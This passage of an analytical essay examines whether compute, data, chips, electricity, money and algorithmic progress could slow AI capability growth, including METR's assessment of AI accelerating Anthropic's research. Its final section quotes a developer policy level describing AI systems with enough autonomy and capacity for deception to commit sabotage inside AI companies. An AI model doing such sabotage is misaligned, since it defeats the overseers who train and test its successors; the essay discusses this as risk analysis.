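| o1 to o3 | 4 months | almost unchanged | 4.4 | 13 |
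| o3 to GPT-5.2 | 8 months | almost unchanged | 6.3 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 months | falling | 7.7 | 13 |

The yearly gain fell from 23 points to 10 while the loss stayed level, as one would expect if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning brought large gains at first and smaller ones later. The gain then rose slightly when the loss started falling again. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so the rise could easily be noise, but the earlier drop is harder to dismiss.

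METR's tentative explanation of 5 December, that OpenAI's models had also been improving by using output tokens better, supports the same conclusion. If it is correct, the sharp improvement in pretraining in 2026 did not show up in the ECI because gains from better use of tokens were shrinking at about the same time. Evaluators could test this by giving every model the same modest number of tokens per question. If the explanation is right, scores should be nearly flat through 2025 and rise steeply in 2026.

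Ord may well have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about AI progress. His forecast of a slowdown depended on pretraining remaining stalled, and pretraining recovered within about four months of his October article. Nobody outside the AI companies can confirm this account, because the companies don't publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's figures for open models bear on the opposite case, in which pretraining stops improving and everything else continues. At a fixed pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, so progress would be about half as fast if pretraining loss stopped falling. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, especially if post-training and longer reasoning were the only ways left to improve. Developers would then put far more money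 and effort into those methods, but they would also sooner face the rising costs that Ord describes.

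## Limits set by data, chips, electricity and money

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both need compute, and developers have been adding it at a pace that can't last. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. To keep that up, developers need ever more text, chips, electricity and money, and a shortage of any one could slow growth in the others.

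Fivefold growth may already be over for single training runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 in mid-2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate of growth, someone would by now have trained a model with about ten times as much compute, but no developer has announced one. McCandlish's figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is below 10²⁶ FLOP. Since companies rarely publish these numbers, outsiders would probably learn of a slowdown late.

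### Training data

A shortage of text would make larger models a poor investment well before it made them impossible, because loss levels off early when the model grows but the amount of training text doesn't. Under Hoffmann's rule that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, five times the compute requires about 2.2 times as much text.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that training sets will grow to about the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, but models on the scale McCandlish describes don't need all that text. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, although much of that text is too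 poor to be useful.

The text could run out sooner if models need more of it per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that they do, because many leading models are now sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The best ratio for such a model might be 240 tokens per parameter. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the estimated 240 trillion in the unfiltered Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

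Developers can reuse training text. The same essay cites a 2023 experiment in which repeating text up to about five times did little harm, so 80 trillion good tokens might be as useful as 400 trillion.

Rewording training text seems to work better than repeating it. In its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared training on the same text ten times with training once on each of ten rewordings. Accuracy on short factual questions was about 24% with repetition and 29% with rewording. The rewordings added no facts, but they seem to have helped the model learn the ones already in the text.

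Training on text written by AI also carries a risk called model collapse. In a 2024 Nature paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, trained the next on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. Each model produced unusual material slightly less often than it appeared in the training data, so rare material disappeared first, and the later models wrote nonsense. This happened because each generation's output largely replaced the human text. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added the new output to it, the models did not collapse.

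A developer can do the same, and can also filter what its models write. In mathematics and programming, a checker can discard wrong answers, so the remaining text contains information the model didn't reliably have before. No such checker exists for most of history or for literary taste, so synthetic text is less likely to replace human writing there.

Reinforcement learning needs checkable tasks instead of text. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that the supply of these tasks was the main constraint on reinforcement learning. If people have to build the tasks by hand, growth in supply depends on how many skilled people a company can hire. If models can generate them, it depends mostly on compute. Either way, a company can partly relieve the shortage by spending more money, which it could not do if all useful data had to come from the existing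 web.

The evidence so far suggests that a data shortage has not stopped progress in pretraining. Pretraining loss fell at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and Patel and Han credit better data for most of the recent progress. A shortage could still limit training runs of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP or more, for which nobody has published results.

### The length of a training run

Some of the growth in training compute came from using chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the leading training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that this accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018. The length of a run is limited because a developer who starts a very long one is stuck with methods and chips that will be out of date by the end.

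A short calculation gives the best length. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date. A run of T years must start T years earlier, when methods and chips were worse by a factor of e^(−gT), where g is their combined rate of improvement. The value of the run is then proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.35 times. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. On the current trend, developers would reach it around May 2027, but the 90% confidence interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

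In this formula, a four-month run already has about 80% of the value of a run of the best length, so a developer whose runs take three or four months has little to gain by lengthening them. Faster progress in methods makes the best length shorter. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would be under six months.

Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, other things being equal. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once or by spreading a run over several data centres.

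### Chips

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, though more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

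The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. If they start at 20% and keep quadrupling while the world triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the chip industry.

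The chip industry takes years to expand. Redwood Research estimated in May 2025 that about 15% of chip-factory capacity was making AI chips, which leaves fewer than three doublings before further growth depends on new factories. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, buying chips already in production takes about half a year, building an ordinary data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. The essay estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors are also likely to want to see what one stage earns before they fund the next. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend implies.

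Spending has grown faster than that forecast assumed. The forecast started from growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* now puts the growth in compute spending at 3 times a year for OpenAI and 4 times for Anthropic. The waits for factories could still matter later, because neither company has yet reached the scale at which it would need new factories built for it.

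Better chips relieve the shortage somewhat. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but mostly in one jump, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Transistors are shrinking more slowly than they used to, so designers depend more on other improvements, such as less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Designers can halve the number of bits only a few times before the numbers become too coarse for training. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, so a cheaper processor alone doesn't make the chip much cheaper.

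### Electricity

In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first and chips second. It still thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. The table compares that forecast with the latest figures, with chips given in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power).

| | 2024 forecast for 2030 | Latest figure |
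|---|---|---|
| Largest campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | approaching 1 gigawatt |
| Chips | 100 million available for training | about 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Largest training run | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in mid-2025 |

Data center construction is on schedule or ahead of it. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, the record would grow from 1 gigawatt to 5 in about two years. Planned construction dates have also moved earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion, a site of over 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030. It now projects that the site will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of today's largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis.

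It is harder to say whether training runs are on schedule. If Colossus 2 ran for 100 days at 30% of its peak speed, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Grok 4's total, but a company may prefer to use the chips to serve customers. If training compute tripled every year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. The forecast was about what is feasible, so it could prove correct even if no developer chose to train a model that large.

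Electricity remains a constraint in some places. A gigawatt is roughly the demand of a million US homes, and few local grids have that much to spare. The most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five years to build. Large power deals also meet opposition. When Amazon wanted 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs.

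Companies can power a large training run by building their own gas or solar plants or by spreading the run over several regions. Epoch AI expected the plants to take three to five years from the decision to build them, and this delay is a larger problem than the cost. Epoch AI expected the power infrastructure for a run in 2030 to cost about 40% as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too. The run would also not bring the US close to the limit of its generating capacity, which is about 1,200 gigawatts, since Epoch AI expected it to need about 6 gigawatts.

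### Money

Given enough time, money can relieve most of these shortages, so a lack of money may be what finally slows the growth of compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell by 70% in a year to about $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Some of the planned spending is also late. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were behind in delivering capacity.

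The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It puts their potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

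The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Google and Amazon, for example, have invested in Anthropic, which has promised to buy computing from both. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, its backers could lose an investment and a large customer at the same time. The Bank is concerned that trouble in one part of the financial system would spread to others, but it does not predict that AI investment will fall.

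Ed Zitron, a writer and longtime critic of the AI industry, expects a collapse. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) argues that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself. He puts the cost of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $9.5–15 trillion, based on a price of $80–100 billion per gigawatt quoted by Nvidia's chief executive, but those inputs give $15–19 trillion. He estimates that lenders provide barely $250 billion a year for data centres, and he takes recent share sales by the big technology companies as a sign that debt is getting harder to obtain.

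The total depends heavily on the assumed price. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt in up-front costs, the same data centres would cost about $7 trillion. Zitron is probably right that lenders won't pay for everything on the list, even at that price. But companies often announce more than they build, and if they finish half of the planned sites, compute will still grow a great deal, though more slowly than the announcements imply.

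Zitron's argument about Anthropic is easier to check. He counts about $375 billion in commitments to buy computing and chips, and says the company needs revenue of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for them. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the start of 2026, $30 billion by the end of March and reportedly almost $45 billion by May. To reach Zitron's figure, it now has to grow about fourfold in roughly three years, after growing tenfold in 2025 alone. Its costs are also rising quickly, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

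Customers also want more AI than the industry can provide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Some of that demand may depend on prices that don't cover the full cost, but an imminent glut still seems unlikely. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, whereas The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck in building data centres.

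The current growth is unsustainable in the long run even if Zitron is wrong. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Seven doublings from $1 trillion would exceed the world's present output. Spending could keep growing this fast for more than a few years only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

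Growth in compute will therefore very likely slow, perhaps before 2030, though similar forecasts have been premature. In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was already telling policymakers to prepare for a slowdown. There is some sign of one in spending plans for 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion that year, an increase of about 37%, compared with recent growth of roughly 70% a year. If chips also give 49% more performance per dollar, that money would buy about twice as much new computing power as in 2026, whereas the amount bought now grows about 2.5 times a year.

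### What slower compute growth would do to capability

The best-developed estimate of the effect comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model the time horizon, Y, as

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute as well. If E is the compute for experiments, A grows according to

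dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much more progress comes from extra experiments, and β allows for ideas getting harder to find. In the long run, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A company that slows its purchases of compute therefore loses twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. Under the model, this implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. The rates are measured in doublings per year, so halving fourfold annual growth (two doublings) gives twofold annual growth (one doubling).

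Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, though it flattened a little for the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, a model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At a success rate of 80%, the delay would be seven years. If the flattening they saw in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

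There are good reasons to expect a smaller or later effect. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, also predicted a slowdown, but one partly offset by greater investment in algorithms. Redwood Research suggests that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did, since developers would still be working out how to use the compute they had. The model also assumes that only compute limits experiments, which rules out AI systems speeding up research by doing researchers' work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this assumption may well be wrong.

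Recent data also fit the model poorly. Between o3 and GPT-5.2, the time horizon of OpenAI's models doubled about every four months, compared with seven in the older trend, while the company's computing power kept growing about fourfold a year, as it had in 2024. The faster progress must have come from something else, most likely reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Compute clearly matters, but the exact proportionality is doubtful.

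Even if the model is right, slower growth in compute doesn't produce a plateau. If AI spending stayed at its present level permanently, companies would still buy better chips each year, and at the current rate of improvement their compute would eventually grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. It would grow faster at first, because this year's purchases are large compared with the chips already in use. In the data Whitfill and colleagues used, time horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so a time horizon that used to double every seven months would double about every 21 months. Time horizons would then take six or seven years to grow from 12 hours to one month, instead of a little over two.

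In this model, capability would stop growing only if developers stopped adding compute for both training and experiments. Spending would have to fall enough to cancel out the improvement in chips, and the fall would have to last for years. Even then, capability could keep growing if researchers, or AI systems working in their place, found better algorithms without more compute.

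## Better algorithms and automated AI research

A developer that can't get more compute can still build better models by using what it has more efficiently. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a developer reach a given capability with less compute.

Suppose a model takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, and the compute needed to reach its level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, reaching that level will take 10²⁴ FLOP, one twenty-seventh of the original amount. A company that had added no chips could then do what would take 27 times as many chips with today's methods. Effective compute is researchers' term for the amount of compute adjusted for such improvements in methods.

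New methods reduce the compute needed to match an old model. Counting that reduction as growth in effective compute assumes that the methods help equally in building a model better than any that exists.

### How fast algorithms improve

In a 2024 study of 231 language models, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Much of this gain came from two inventions. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, equaled nearly two years of average progress, and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and training text equaled 8 to 16 months. But Epoch AI attributed only 5–40% of the overall improvement to algorithms, and the rest to more compute and data.

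An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects later estimates, including those of Aaron Scher and of Hans Gundlach and colleagues.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold | |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |

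The 2024 study's range is wider than the original because it was recalculated with newer data. Scher's range accompanies a best guess of 20-fold, slightly above the measured median of 16.

The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish training compute. Some researchers track the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability, which can give absurd results when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Other researchers fit one formula to all the models at once, and the answer depends on the formula. One paper by the newsletter's author assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as little as a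 ninth of the paper's estimate.

The faster estimates also tend to measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one on its output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% as much training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first. If the best models stopped improving, distillation would keep making their abilities cheaper and more widely available, without necessarily producing new ones. Distillation can't explain all of the fast estimates, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

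Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's 2025 model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as its 2020 model GPT-3, but scores far better on the knowledge test MMLU. From this comparison, the newsletter's author estimates a two- to fivefold gain a year. For all of training, including reinforcement learning, he or she guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. "Several-fold a year" is therefore a reasonable estimate, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact one.

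### Gains that depend on scale

Part of this progress may have happened only because developers kept adding compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network used in language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

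Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the move to transformers and Chinchilla's rebalancing, and the other improvements examined added little. After these two changes, developers' measured efficiency kept rising as they trained larger models, even without new inventions. In a study of past models, this would look like steady algorithmic progress, but it would stop if compute stopped growing.

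None of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷, so the result assumes that the trend holds for at least five more orders of magnitude. The team also took its figure for the effect of better data from earlier literature and left out post-training. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that capability has recently risen without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

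Better algorithms also depend on compute because researchers need it to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that work in small training runs fail in large ones. A company without spare compute for large tests would have trouble telling which of its ideas were good.

### How AI could speed up its own development

People used to do nearly all of the research behind algorithmic progress. AI now does a growing share, so better models could help produce still better ones. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought divides this feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026).

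1. A more capable model does more research work, or better work.
2. That work adds to total research effort, which also includes the compute for experiments. If a company can run only 100 experiments a week and its staff already have 100 good ideas, extra researchers can do little more than improve the choice of ideas.
3. Greater research effort produces a more capable model, and the loop begins again.

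Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of compute, doubling its software's efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers, and experiments are never a bottleneck. If efficiency doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles, each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before. The company also has twice as many researchers each time, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

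If each doubling of research instead quadruples efficiency, the next doubling takes half as long, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If a doubling raises efficiency only 1.4-fold, the next one takes 1.4 times as long, so progress slows but doesn't stop.

Published estimates of these returns fall on both sides of the dividing line. Many of them assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, and if the true rate is faster, a runaway is more likely than they suggest. They also credit research with gains that may have come from scale, and correcting for that would make a runaway less likely. The newsletter's author thinks the second correction matters more and that a runaway is unlikely but possible.

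### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees to the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

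The team did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the team did get the models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using the models. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's version of the ECI has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted about equally well. It fell to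 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

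AI may help by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Anthropic had independently reached a similar estimate. Its public report in August put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

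Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more for the cause than for the speed. The results also apply mainly to tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and choosing which experiment to run next is not that kind of task.

### How much faster the researchers work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But the estimate could be right even if the pace of progress only doubled, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still run for a week.

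In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If finding better algorithms depends equally on research work and on compute for experiments, work has to rise by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. It has to rise further because researchers use up the easy ideas faster, which makes new ones harder to find. Cotra's total estimate is about tenfold, but it is very uncertain.

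Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI coding tools, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that eight times as much code of the same quality would still mean researchers get more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

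A large increase would have surprised careful observers only months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff do everything four times as fast.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024, only a year later, METR may not have found a feedback loop. If Anthropic's speed-up had come on top of OpenAI's, the best score overall should be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, but it is rising only about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to attribute Anthropic's to a different cause.

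This fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR also thinks other factors mattered then. The main disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later. METR had an advantage here because it saw internal measures of reinforcement learning and of the compute used for each kind of training, which should have shown any increase in reinforcement learning compute. But better training tasks could have kept progress fast without more compute, and readers can't tell whether METR ruled that out.

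METR's data on unreleased models fit nostalgebraist's explanation, in which the line simply became steeper. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate, but the unreleased models don't fit that explanation. In dprkay's alternative fit, which has both a jump and a steeper line, the later slope is 1.63 times the old one. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The slope should keep getting steeper as models improve if AI is driving the acceleration, but should hold for a while and then flatten if reinforcement learning is driving it.

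Compute for experiments offers a third explanation. METR's finding about compute concerns training, but a company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research work)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

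If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much research work. If experiment compute also doubles relative to that trend, it takes only twice as much. After accounting for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. The argument rests partly on what Anthropic had reason to do, but if it is right, a shortage of compute would hurt automated research more than we would expect from METR's 80% figure.

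### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Davidson takes METR's report at face value, and the first stage now looks much stronger to him than he had thought, because about two years' worth of progress on the ECI seems to have produced a great deal of extra research work. For the second stage, the report is evidence against the extreme view that more research work hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The third stage looks slightly stronger, since some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier. Overall, Davidson thinks the loop could go either way.

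The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement in AI leads to enough new research to produce another equally large improvement, without more people or compute.

Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, so benchmark scores overstate what a model can contribute, and that the impressive numbers companies report come with sharply diminishing returns. Ideas also get harder to find, and keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. His evidence includes OpenAI's data on its own research and the gap between the time horizons that ECI scores imply and those that companies see in practice. He also saw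 no sign of runaway acceleration.

This estimate depends on how one measures progress. A straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither scale measures how much research a model can do, which the loop depends on. A ten-point gain on the ECI might barely help a researcher at one level but replace most of the researcher's work at a higher one. In that case, a loop that looked weak in the past could become much stronger even if the ECI kept rising at the same rate.

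METR's assessment, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, weakened his claim that progress was not accelerating, at least for Anthropic's models and well-specified tasks. It did not show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI can double the pace of progress once and still bring smaller gains in every later round.

A newer experiment tested the first stage more directly. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

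Random assignment makes this better evidence than a poll in which staff rate their own productivity, and nostalgebraist's objection doesn't apply to it. But it was a pilot on a single task that suits AI well because a timer can check every attempt. It shows that a newer model can make a researcher considerably faster, but not how much of that speedup remains once the researcher has to wait for large experiments, which is the second stage and the main point of dispute.

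### When a limit on compute limits capability

The second condition for a natural limit is that it must hold on every route to greater capability. Suppose training compute has grown fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, so effective compute has grown fifteenfold a year. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 41% of its old pace, measured in tenfold increases in effective compute. If algorithms had instead been improving tenfold a year and continued to do so, the figure would be 59%.

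These figures are probably too high if only human researchers look for better algorithms. Gains that depend on scale would disappear, and if compute for experiments also stopped growing, good ideas would be harder to identify. Automated research could offset some of this loss. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold a year to ninefold, overall progress would run at 81% of its old pace even if training compute stopped growing.

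But automated researchers also need compute. From a chart that OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of AI use was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of that, the company can afford only a few more doublings per researcher. A hard limit on compute would force developers to choose between running automated researchers, testing their ideas and training the next model.

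A shortage of text is a weaker limit because much algorithmic progress comes from improving data. Developers could still run out of good ways to improve it.

A limit on compute would therefore probably slow progress in capability a great deal, and by more if Gundlach or Tadepalli is right. It would stop progress only if nearly all the remaining improvements in methods and data depended on more compute. Anthropic's recent models make that hard to believe. By most estimates, the majority of them took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet Claude Fable 5 scores more than 20 points higher on the ECI. Anthropic's total compute was growing quickly at the time, so these results don't show what would happen if a company had to stop adding compute for research as well as training.

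## Whether a stop would come before dangerous capabilities

A natural limit can prevent a catastrophe only if it takes effect before models become dangerous, which is the third of the four conditions. The leading developers have defined levels of dangerous capability, and OpenAI has already concluded that one of its models reached the company's highest level for hacking.

### How developers define a dangerous level

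Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains four levels:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of the few hundred people in the world with the right skills.
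- AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. This is Anthropic's level for loss of human control. It applies first inside AI companies, where models help to train and test their successors.
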